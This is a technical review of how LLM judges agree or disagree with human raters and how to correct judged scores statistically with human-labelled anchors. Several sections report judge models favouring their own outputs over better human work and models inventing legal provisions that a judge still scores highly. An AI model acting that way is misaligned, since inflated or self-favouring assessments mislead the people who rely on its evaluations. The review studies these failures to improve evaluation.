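Even the right rater may find two ratings equally defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that most studies force raters to choose one option and then treat the most common choice as correct. This can make a judge look harsh even when it shares the raters' view.

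Suppose 60 of 100 people think a comment could fairly be called either toxic or not toxic, and the other 40 think it is clearly not toxic. If the 60 all choose "not toxic", the human verdict is unanimous. A judge that also accepts both labels but chooses "toxic" will be marked wrong, while a judge that accepts only "not toxic" will agree with all 100 people.

Guerdan's group recommends asking raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected using the usual forced-choice ratings, where raters must pick one option, performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using this method.

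The size of the benefit depends on how people behave when in doubt. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, applied the idea to existing ratings of online comments. The raters had to choose a single answer, so the researchers had to assume how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They measured how often each judge would agree with people on whether to allow or block a comment.

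| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Judge chosen by agreement with the majority | Judge chosen by the multiple-answer method | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% | 61% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% | 68% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% | 100% |

The multiple-answer method was much better when many raters had hidden doubts and much worse when few did. Forced choices do not reveal how many raters have such doubts, so evaluators need to measure this on at least a sample.

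An easier solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the researchers' simulations, one rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The "maybe" ratings can also be used to check whether a judge finds the same cases ambiguous as people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* notes that a judge can differ from people on this even when its scores match theirs overall.

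### Fifteen satisfied users out of twenty

Studies that ask the users themselves are often small, because interviews take time. Suppose that 15 of 20 users are satisfied with a system. The best estimate of the satisfaction rate is 75%, but another 20 users might easily have given a different result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of plausible rates:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

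Here p is the observed share (0.75), n is the number of users (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from roughly 53% to 89%. A judge's estimate of 60% satisfaction would seem 15 points too low and an estimate of 85% would seem 10 points too high, yet either could be right about users in general. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take nearly 300 users.

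The comparison is more precise if the judge scores the same 20 responses that the users rated, but McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, and there may be very few. If the judge rejected three responses that the users had liked and agreed with them on the other 17, it would appear to underestimate satisfaction by 15 percentage points, but the p-value would be 0.25.

Many ratings from one person carry less information than the same number from different people. If the 1,044 judgments by MyScholarQA's 21 users were independent, the interval around their 73% satisfaction rate would be about 70% to 76%. But a person who rates generously tends to do so throughout. If two judgments by the same person correlated at only 0.1, the 1,044 judgments would carry about as much information as 180 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 66% to 80%.

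Dong and colleagues report that GPT-4 surpassed people on the survey questions it was certain about, but this reads too much into small numbers. GPT-4 was right on 38 of 48 such questions (95% interval 66% to 88%), and the crowd workers were right on 30 of the 42 they were certain about (56% to 83%), so the lead could easily be chance. The two sets of questions also differed, because GPT-4 and the workers were certain about different ones.

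Small studies are especially weak evidence that a problem is rare. If a system gave dangerous advice to 14% of its users, a study of 20 people would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. But a single documented case proves that the system can give such advice.

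## Why judges score too low in some tests and too high in others

The average scores of LLM judges range from about a third of the scale below the human average to three quarters of the scale above it. The table gives each signed gap as a percentage of the width of the scale, so one point on a scale from 1 to 5 is 25%. Where the table shows a range, it covers several judges or several groups of responses.

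| Responses | Human raters | Signed gap (% of scale) |
|---|---|---|
| American school essays | Trained raters | −31 to −12 |
| Three other essay collections | Human markers | −31 or lower to −1 |
| Advice to managers, one criterion | Experts | −27 |
| Brazilian practice essays | Website graders | −19 to +3 |
| Estonian essays, 9th grade | Pairs of assessors | −14 to +6 |
| Replies written to meet a user's rubric | Annotators | −11 |
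| Colonoscopy advice | Medically trained raters | −9 to 0 |
| Bar exam paper with full marks, arithmetic corrected | Examiners | −6 to −2 |
| Answers drawn from documents (PersonalAI 2.0) | Three graders | −3 |
| Answers about past conversations (MemSIF) | Two graders | 0 |
| Answers about past conversations (REMem) | The researchers | +3 |
| Student policy assistant, groundedness | Three raters | +2 |
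| Student policy assistant, correctness | Three raters | +10 |
| Work that people did with a chatbot | Laboratory members | +4 to +8 |
| Merchant risk reports | 26 payments experts | +5 |
| Personalised replies compared with generic ones | Crowd workers | +6 to +21 |
| Estonian essays, 12th grade | Pairs of assessors | +6 to +17 |
| Bar exam paper with a bare pass | Examiners | +14 to +17 |
| Answers from GPT-2, two small local judges | Nine annotators | +10 and +23 |
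| Willingness to use a customer-service agent again | The users | +21 |
| Replies written to avoid a user's rubric | Annotators | +27 |
| Polish legal exam | Examining committee | +51 to +77 |
| Indian health questions | Native speakers | Above 0 (charts only) |

Counting how many of these tests went each way cannot show whether judges are usually harsh or lenient, because the tests are not a random sample. Most papers on LLM judges publish only agreement or correlation, and researchers are more likely to examine a gap that surprised them. Whether a judge scores too low or too high depends partly on the work being judged. In the two studies that separate good work from poor, the bar exam and the replies written for or against a user's rubric, the same judges scored the good work too low and the poor work too high.

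*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) reports the largest gap between human and LLM scores. Three AI models took the Polish exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The exam committee gave the models' written judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, while GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85.

Three other tests in the table also produced scores that were too high, though by much less. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that explains a university's rules on postponing exams. Three people gave its answers an average of 1.24 out of 2 for correctness, and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.44. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five leading models from late 2025 to score reports on how risky different kinds of merchant are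 for a payment network. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher than the experts' on a ten-point scale. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B overrated answers from GPT-2, a very small and old model, by 23.0 points out of 100, and Qwen2.5 7B overrated them by 9.5.

### Prompts that ask for a strict judge

The simplest possible cause of low scores is an instruction to be harsh. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark of how well chatbots follow preferences that users reveal over long conversations. The prompt for its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, begins "You are a strict evaluator."

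*PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents adapt to how a user likes to work, such as how often the user wants to confirm an action. Its judges must name the turns in the conversation that support each score, and the prompt tells them to "choose the lowest confident score" where evidence is missing.

This second instruction makes the judge give a low score when there is no evidence. Suppose one conversation in ten gives no evidence about an agent's timing, and people would give those conversations a 4 out of 5. If the judge gives them a 1, the agent's average timing score falls by 0.3 points.

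Neither study tested how its wording affects the scores. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.878 between the judge's scores and a person's on 100 responses. The judge also gave each of the five scores about as often as the person did, so there is no sign of a large gap. Li and colleagues had five volunteers rate 20 conversations but report only rank correlations, between 0.52 and 0.78, which would not reveal a constant difference between the volunteers' scores and the judges'. The volunteers also used the same criteria as the judges, so if those included the rule about missing evidence, it would have lowered the volunteers' scores too.

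Other studies did vary the prompt. A warning against leniency hardly lowered GPT-4.1's scores for the Estonian essays. When Kucia and colleagues added the full rubric, their judges became less harsh in one format and harsher in another. So prompts can change severity, but not by a predictable amount. The claim that the word "strict" lowers scores is still an inference.

### Context the judge did not have

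Missing context is the best-established cause of scores that are too low. A judge that has not seen why a response is appropriate may mistake a correct detail for an invented one. Liu and colleagues showed this by removing the messages in which users had stated their preferences.

Judges that saw the full conversation rejected far fewer appropriate replies, so more context removes most of this error when the missing information exists in writing. A stronger model without that context probably would not help much, since it could only guess at the contents of messages it had not seen. Sometimes only the user has the information, such as the format a researcher wanted from MyScholarQA, and a summary of the user's past ratings supplies only part of it.

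Context alone does not make a judge accurate either. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it still scored the Polish judgments far too high.

### Valid alternatives and cautious wording

Judges can also reject a good response because it does the task in an unexpected way. Judges that compare responses with a stored answer reject some correct paraphrases, and errors in the stored answers cause more false rejections. Open-ended tasks can be done correctly in many more ways. If a task asks for a website where users can delete items from a list, one page might have a delete button and another might let users drag items to a bin. Both are valid, but a judge looking for a button may report that the second page lacks the function.

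*WebDevJudge* (2025), a benchmark that compares judges with human experts on pairs of web pages, identified this failure to recognise equivalent functions as one reason the judges did worse than the experts. The judges did worse even when they could operate the pages instead of seeing a fixed view. This explanation comes from an analysis of the judges' errors, not from an experiment that changed only how a function was built. Because the experts chose between pages instead of scoring each one, the study does not show whether the judges' scores were too low or too high. A rubric that describes what users must be able to do, instead of which control they should find, might reduce the problem.

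The same difficulty could arise when a response interprets a text. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 712 excerpts from interviews with eight mathematics teachers. For each excerpt, five models each wrote one sentence about what the speaker was trying to express. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the sentences, and trained raters with access to the full transcripts scored 60 of them. The judge broadly agreed with the raters about which models did better, but its scores were often very different from theirs. Its ratings for faithfulness and correctness differed most from theirs on non-literal and nuanced readings.

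One possible reason is that the judge's criteria conflicted with the task. The models had to convey the speaker's meaning without repeating the wording, while the faithfulness measure checks that a response stays grounded in the text provided. A good interpretation of an ironic remark may therefore seem unsupported. This explanation is an inference, and part of the difference may exist because people used other criteria, namely accuracy, nuance and coherence.

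Cautious wording can lower a score even when the content is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers containing phrases that express confidence or doubt. In these experiments, all the judges, including GPT-4o, were biased against such phrases, especially those expressing doubt. An answer that begins "I'm not certain, but" may score lower than the same answer without those words. The judges tested are now old, and current models may behave differently.

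Penalizing doubt is sometimes reasonable, since a user who asks for a capital city wants a clear answer. In health advice, however, a good answer may include honest uncertainty, and a judge that marks it down rewards overconfidence. A rubric could state when caution deserves credit, though the study's results do not show that this would work.

### A preference for certain numbers

Some judges favour a particular number whatever it stands for. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested small open models by having them score summaries of news articles for coherence on four five-point scales, numbered 0 to 4, 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. Only the numbers differed, so an ideal judge would place each summary at the same position on all four scales.

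On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models mostly gave a 4 and Qwen2.5 models mostly gave a 2. Smaller Qwen2.5 models also favoured 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, where people most often chose 3. The same favourite number is thus a middling mark on one scale and the worst possible mark on the other. (The program recorded the lowest score whenever it could not read a judge's answer, which may have added some 2s on the scale from 2 to 6. It cannot explain the preference for 2 on the scale from 0 to 4, where the lowest score is 0.)

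The experiment therefore shows that this preference can make a judge harsh or lenient, depending on the scale. The preference weakened as the Qwen models increased in size from 3 to 14 billion parameters, but it did not disappear. The experiment included no larger models, so it cannot show whether today's strongest judges have the same preference.

Changing the prompt helps. Qwen2.5 14B had a rank correlation with people of 0.468 on the usual scale from 1 to 5, but only 0.313 on the scale from 2 to 6. Fujinuma also tested a correction called contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model from the same family to cancel the shared habit. For each possible score s, the program calculates

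log p(s) from the large model − λ × log p(s) from the small model

and chooses the score with the highest result. Here p(s) is the probability that a model gives to s, and λ controls how strongly the small model counts.

Suppose the large model gives a score of 2 a probability of 50% and a score of 3 a probability of 40%, while the small model gives them 70% and 10%. With λ = 0.5, the result is −0.51 for the 2 and 0.24 for the 3. The judge now gives a 3, because the large model favored 2 less strongly than the bias shared by the model family would predict. On the scale from 2 to 6, the method raised the correlation for Qwen2.5 14B from 0.313 to 0.426 and brought the spread of its scores closer to that of human scores. It requires access to the models' probabilities, which providers of commercial models may not offer.

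### Scores that bunch near the top

Many judges give high marks to almost everything when they see one response at a time. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 open models score pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts, with one preferred and one rejected response in each pair. The judges scored each response separately, without a reference answer. Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, but some judges gave the rejected ones between 7 and 8.

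Llama 3 70B often gave both responses in a pair the same score. On a scale from 1 to 5, it scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5%, and lower in 7.4%. A scale from 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1%. The share of pairs in the right order rose to 61.2%, but the share in the wrong order also rose, to 11.7%.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses seem strong when a judge has nothing to compare them with. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test with references. These responses also had no human scores, so some of the rejected ones may have deserved a 7. Judges do not always give high scores, either. On FLASK, an older collection that the same paper uses, GPT-4 gave 2,001 responses an average of 3.62 out of 5, and people gave them an average of 3.81.

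One remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. If a judge gives 55% to a score of 8, 25% to 7 and 20% to 6, it will usually print an 8. The weighted average is

0.55 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 + 0.20 × 6 = 7.35

Another response might have a 55% probability of an 8 and a 45% probability of a 9. The judge would usually give it an 8 as well, but its weighted average is 8.45. Using the weighted average, or a similar score based on the probability that a response is good, raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. This breaks ties, but it does not necessarily bring the judge's average score closer to the human average.

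Detailed instructions have not prevented leniency. The two small judges of GPT-2's answers had a written description of what each fifth of the scale meant. Their scores were also almost perfectly consistent, with Llama giving the same score three times for 97.3% of the answers. In the university test, GPT-5.4 had worked examples of a high, a middling and a low score. Neither study ran its judges without this help, so it may still have reduced the leniency.

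The leniency in the university test depended on the quality of the answers. The assistant runs on Llama 3.2 3B in a compressed form that needs less memory. Farinas and colleagues also tested the uncompressed model through a commercial service. People's average score for correctness rose from 1.24 to 1.43, but GPT-5.4's rose only from 1.44 to about 1.48. The gap shrank from 0.20 to about 0.05, so a university relying on the judge would conclude that the cheaper version was almost as good. (The two versions also ran on different software, so compression may not explain the whole difference in quality.)

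Changing the judge can raise the scores of some systems and lower those of others. In one test, three judges scored seven models using the same rubric and examples. The scores combined correctness with groundedness, which measures whether the policy documents support the answer.

| Judge | Weakest model (of 2) | Strongest model (of 2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 0.66 |
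| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.96 | 1.97 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.83 | 1.86 | 1.03 |

GPT-5.4 scored the weakest model higher than the other two judges did, and scored the strongest model lower. Qwen gave five of the seven models higher scores than GPT-5.4 did, which contradicts the paper's description of Gemini as more generous throughout and Qwen as harsher. People scored only one of the seven, the uncompressed Llama 3.2 3B, which was of middling quality. They gave it 1.57, and the three judges came close, with 1.60, 1.64 and 1.53.

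### Fluent judgments with the wrong law

Karp and colleagues argue that GPT-4o mistook style for substance in the Polish exam. GPT-4.1's judgment looked authentic, and the committee also thought it was sound at first. On closer reading, its members found that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal problem. The table compares the committee's scores with GPT-4o's for this judgment and for the one by Bielik, a much smaller Polish model.

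| Criterion | GPT-4.1: committee | GPT-4.1: judge | Bielik: committee | Bielik: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment | 18 | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Legal provisions | 0 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts | 5 | 27 | 4 | 25 |
| Logic | 7 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Language and style | 7 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 37 | 88 | 8 | 85 |

For GPT-4.1's text, the committee and the judge almost agreed on language, and legal provisions and facts account for 50 of the 51 points separating their scores. This fits the idea that polished writing hid weak legal content. Bielik's text doesn't fit that idea, because the committee gave it only 3 out of 10 for language and found it so terse that it was hard to understand, yet GPT-4o still gave it 85. A tendency to score everything highly explains that result better, since GPT-4o's totals for the three texts were within five points of one another, while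 the committee's were 29 points apart.

The study cannot separate these explanations, because nobody rewrote the judgments in a different style while keeping the legal content the same. It also covers only three texts. The committee knew that AI had written them, which may have lowered its scores, although its members denied being influenced. This bias is unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, especially as the committee identified specific errors, including references to nonexistent provisions.

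Spohn and colleagues found a related effect in an experiment, where replies that merely pretended to know the user received much higher scores for personalisation. This shows that surface features can raise a score, but not that good legal style hides legal errors.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a stronger current model might detect a false citation. A stronger model would not necessarily score more accurately, though, because GPT-5.4 still gave higher scores for correctness than people did in the university test. GPT-4o was already given the marking criteria and the correct analysis, so a better rubric would have to do more than list the qualities to score. It could require the judge to check each cited provision before giving any marks for law, but Karp and colleagues did not test such a prompt.

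### The judge's own work

A judge may also favour text that it wrote or that resembles its own. This may be because the text fits the model's criteria for a good answer, or because the judge relies on the same false information as the writer and so cannot detect the errors.

The merchant risk study lets us estimate the size of this preference. Each of the five models wrote one report and scored all five reports, and the experts scored them without knowing which model had written each one.

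| Model | Experts' score for its report | Its own score for its report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8.81 | 8.80 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.88 | 9.08 | +0.20 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 7.73 | 8.52 | +0.79 |
| Grok 4 | 8.05 | 9.08 | +1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.20 | 9.34 | +1.14 |

On average, the models scored their own reports 0.63 points higher than the experts did. Since the average gap over all 25 scores was 0.46, the 20 scores for other models' reports must have been an average of about 0.42 too high. The models therefore favoured their own work by about 0.2 points. General leniency does not distort this estimate, because every model appears equally often as judge and as writer in both groups of scores. But self-preference explains little of the overall gap, which would fall only from 0.46 to 0.42 without the self-scores.

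Wang and colleagues measure self-preference differently, by comparing a model's score for its own report with the average score from the other four judges. By this measure, GPT-5.1 and Claude underrated their own reports, by 0.33 and 0.31 points. But Claude also scored GPT-5.1's report 0.33 points below the other judges' average, so it may have been a stricter judge overall. Its score for its own report was still slightly above the experts' score.

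Hiding the models' names reduced these differences by 25.8% on average but reversed none of them. The overall gap with the experts fell only from 0.46 to 0.43. Models may recognise their own style without a name, or the differences may have little to do with recognition. The comparison between named and unnamed reports is an experiment, but the study's wider evidence for self-preference is weaker because it comes from only five reports.

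In the university test, all three judges, including GPT-5.4 itself, ranked GPT-5.4's answers first, and the other two gave those answers higher scores than GPT-5.4 did. Farinas and colleagues could neither confirm nor rule out self-preference, because GPT-5.4's lead over the next model was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Using judges from other model families lets researchers check a ranking in this way, although all the judges may share a preference for text written by AI.

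Such a preference can make human work look worse than it is. "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (Epoch AI, November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task, yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. The six included two of the strongest public models, so greater ability alone does not seem to remove the preference.

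When a model judge picks its own work over a human's, the choice does not show whether it overrated its own or underrated the human's, but the human's work loses either way. This matters most when a benchmark uses human answers as the standard to beat. In the test of sleep advice from Google's PH-LLM, the human answers led by so little that a judge with even a slight preference for AI writing could have put the model ahead.

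## Correcting a judged score and reporting it

Scores from a judge known to be strict are a less reliable lower bound on the true scores than they seem, though researchers may publish them as one. Researchers can instead use a modest set of human labels to estimate the true score, but the estimate is usually less precise than the thousands of judged answers suggest.

### When a strict judge gives a minimum

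For a single system, the judged score is a minimum only if the judge's false rejections outnumber its false acceptances. Whether they do depends on the system as well as the judge, since the same judge can underrate a strong system and overrate a weak one.

A judge that scores a model too low in one subject can score it far too high in another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on MMLU-Pro, a demanding set of multiple-choice questions. The judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The benchmark's answer key replaced human raters. Mistral Large scored the small model Gemma 3 12B at 69.9% on biology, where its true score was 76.6%, and at 72.3% on law, where its true score was 33.4%. Anyone who had checked this judge only on biology and treated its scores as safe minimums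 would have set the minimum for law about 39 points too high.

Even if two systems' scores are both true minimums, comparing them can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. In the following example, the judge accepts wrong answers from both systems at the same rate but rejects A's correct answers at three times the rate of the other system's.

| System | True accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Judged score | Signed gap (points) |
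|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12% | 10% | 72.4% | −7.6 |
| B | 76% | 4% | 10% | 75.4% | −0.6 |

A's judged score is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.724, and B's is 0.76 × 0.96 + 0.24 × 0.10 = 0.754. Both scores are indeed minimums, but they put B 3 points ahead when it should be 4 behind. If B were an older system and A its replacement, the developer would discard an improvement.

Agreement rates would not reveal this. The judge agrees with people on 88% of A's answers and 95% of B's, which most researchers would consider good. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can misstate a system's score by up to 10 points in either direction. In the worst case, its ranking of two systems is reliable only if they are more than 20 points apart. The best models often differ by a point or two, and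 to guarantee their order the judge would need to agree with people on over 99% of each model's answers.

They also prove that a weak judge can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose systems sort items into two classes and are scored against the judge's labels, and every system is right wherever the judge is right. The systems then differ only on the items the judge gets wrong. A better system gets more of those items right, and it loses a point for each one because its answer disagrees with the judge's.

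In Fiedler's biology test, the judge Mistral Large reversed the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 was ahead of Qwen 2.5 7B by 76.6% to 71.8%, but Mistral Large put it behind by 69.9% to 82.6%. On the questions used to measure the judge's errors, it accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same mistake, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. Fiedler does not explain why, but neither judge saw the chosen option, so they may have penalised a model that left more of its reasoning unstated.

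### Dividing out the two error rates

Correcting a judged score requires an anchor set, a sample of answers that both people and the judge have scored. More data from the judge cannot replace it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that you cannot tell from a judge's choices between pairs of answers alone whether the winners were better or just written in a style the judge prefers. Any method that claims to separate quality from style using only those choices gets its answer from an assumption, which can be tested only with at least a few trusted labels.

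Lee and colleagues use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It runs the formula for the judged score backwards. With r as the false rejection rate and a as the false acceptance rate,

corrected score = (judged score − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 2,000 answers. People and the judge also mark 100 anchors, which the researchers drew at random from the same system's answers. People accept 78 of the anchors. The judge rejects 10 of those 78 and accepts 3 of the other 22, so r is 10/78, or 12.8%, and a is 3/22, or 13.6%. The corrected score is

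(0.700 − 0.136) / (1 − 0.128 − 0.136) = 76.6%

The uncertainty in this figure has three sources: the 2,000 judged answers are only a sample, and both error rates are estimates. Lee and colleagues combine them in a standard error,

√[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (1 − r − a)

where s is the judged score, p the corrected score, n the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct anchors. Here the three terms under the root are 0.00011, 0.00029 and 0.00084, so most of the uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate. The standard error is 4.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of 9.4 points either way. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also makes small adjustments to each rate, which make it more dependable with few anchors, and runs from about 66% to 87%.

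Using the judge has made the estimate less precise, since the 100 human labels alone give 78% with a margin of 8.1 points. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. If r and a are both 10% and the anchor set is large, the corrected score is more precise than the human labels alone for any system with a true accuracy between about 17% and 83%. If both are 13%, close to the rates in the example, the range shrinks to between 29% and 71%, which excludes this system. Above about 15%, there is no such range.

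None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on using human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. But the task matters as much as the judge. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

The correction can also produce impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. The judge's false acceptance rate was 3.2% (3 of 94 pairs), so when the judge found fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gave a negative share, which the researchers recorded as zero.

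### Adding back the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, takes a simpler route. It ignores the two error rates and adds the average difference between human and judge on the anchors to the judge's overall average:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the anchors

In the example, people accepted 78 of the 100 anchors and the judge accepted 71 (68 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones). Adding the difference of 7 percentage points to the judged score of 70% gives a corrected score of 77%. The same calculation works for marks out of five or ten.

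The same arithmetic improved the essay marks only a little, but correcting a benchmark score is easier because only the average has to be right. Errors on individual answers do no harm as long as the anchors capture the judge's average error.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two corrections. They prove that with randomly chosen anchors and an imperfect judge, prediction-powered inference is always the more precise. They also examine a tuned version, which gives the judge less weight when it tracks people poorly:

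corrected score = human average on the anchors + λ × (judge's average on the other answers − judge's average on the anchors)

Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight in the example is about 0.58, which gives an estimate of 0.78 + 0.58 × (0.70 − 0.71) = 77.4%. For right-or-wrong verdicts and a large sample, no other valid method that uses only these labels and verdicts can be more precise.

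| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 70.0% | ±2.0 |
| 100 human labels alone | 78.0% | ±8.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76.6% | ±9.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 77.0% | ±7.2 |
| Tuned version | 77.4% | ±6.1 |

The raw score has the narrowest margin of error in the table but is the least trustworthy figure. Its margin covers only the sampling error from choosing 2,000 answers, not the judge's errors. All the other estimates fall well outside that range.

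The Rogan–Gladen correction can be the better choice despite its wide margin, because it requires the judge's error rates, but not the share of correct answers, to be the same on the anchors as on the benchmark. Suppose the researchers had instead collected 50 correct and 50 wrong anchors to study the judge's mistakes, and the judge rejected 6 of the correct ones and accepted 7 of the wrong ones. People would have accepted 50 anchors and the judge 51, so prediction-powered inference would lower the score to 69%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give about 76%.

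### Why 2,000 judged answers add so little

Prediction-powered inference narrows the margin from 8.1 points to 7.2, which is worth about 27 extra human labels. The 2,000 judged answers settle the judge's average almost exactly. What remains uncertain is how far that average is from the human one, and the evidence for this is still just 100 anchors. The variance of the estimate shows the balance:

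s(1 − s)/n + (d − g²)/m = 0.000105 + 0.001251

Here d is the share of anchors on which people and the judge disagree (0.13), g is the average difference (0.07), and m is the number of anchors. The second term is 12 times the first. If the judge marked a million answers instead of 2,000, the margin would shrink only from 7.2 points to 6.9. Using 400 anchors with the same pattern of disagreement would reduce it from 7.2 points to 4.0.

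A better judge would also reduce the margin. If the judge had disagreed with people on only three of the 100 anchors, rejecting two correct answers and accepting one wrong one, the margin would be about 3.9 points.

Dorner and colleagues show that correction can make each human label count for at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. This limit holds however many answers the judge marks. In the example, ρ² is 0.45, so 100 human labels with the correction can give at most the precision of 182 without it.

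They also prove that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, the multiplier cannot exceed two for right-or-wrong verdicts. Developers are usually in this position when they have a new model that may be better than every available judge. In experiments on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, they found larger savings only when strong models judged much weaker ones.

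Results were worse on real votes from Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues took between 414 and 494 comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with each of three rivals, used a tenth of the human votes as anchors, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge every comparison. The tuned method's intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 points wide, about the same as the 41 to 49 human votes would have given without a judge. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, covering most of the possible range from 0% to 100%. The judges' raw win rates were not a reliable alternative, because in half of the six pairings of judge and rival, the intervals around them never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits of the data.

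Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses simulations to support a rule of thumb that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example only just qualifies. Arawjo's software will not correct a score if there are fewer than 15 human labels.

### Borrowing one system's anchors for another

Human labels for every new system are expensive, so it is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction allows this if the judge treats correct answers alike whoever wrote them, and likewise wrong ones. The reversal between A and B shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the researchers have anchors only for B. Correcting both scores with B's error rates gives

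A: (0.724 − 0.10) / 0.86 = 72.6%

B: (0.754 − 0.10) / 0.86 = 76.0%

B's score is now right, but A's is still 7.4 points too low. B's false lead has grown from 3.0 points to 3.4, and it now looks more trustworthy because the scores have been corrected. The formula would return A's true score of 80% if it used the judge's error rates on A's answers.

The error grows as the judge gets worse, because the correction divides by 1 − r − a, which was only 0.38 when Mistral Large judged Qwen on biology. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead of Qwen, but when Fiedler used Qwen's anchors to correct both models, Gemma's false deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0, with an interval from 19 to 49.

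Fiedler recommends calculating 1 − r − a for each system and reporting how much it differs between them. In biology the difference was 0.29, far too large to be chance, so the check would have given good reason not to share anchors. In mathematics it was 0.12, which could have been chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, when the two models were really 0.3 points apart. Sharing anchors can therefore be unsafe even when the check passes.

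Using separate anchors for each model worked better. In mathematics, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference estimated the difference between the models to be within a point of zero. In biology, it identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true figure.

The main reason seems to be an unlucky set of anchors. The published error rates imply that Gemma answered 193 of the 239 anchor questions correctly and Qwen 163, a lead of 12.6 points, while Gemma's lead on the remaining questions was only 4.8 points. The tuned method gives little weight to a judge this poor, so its result stays close to the anchor scores. The intervals should account for this kind of luck, but here they were too narrow.

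*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore, 2025) had more success with sharing. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and the same models judged all of it. People marked the feedback from six of the models. The judges were lenient, and most recognised over 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones.

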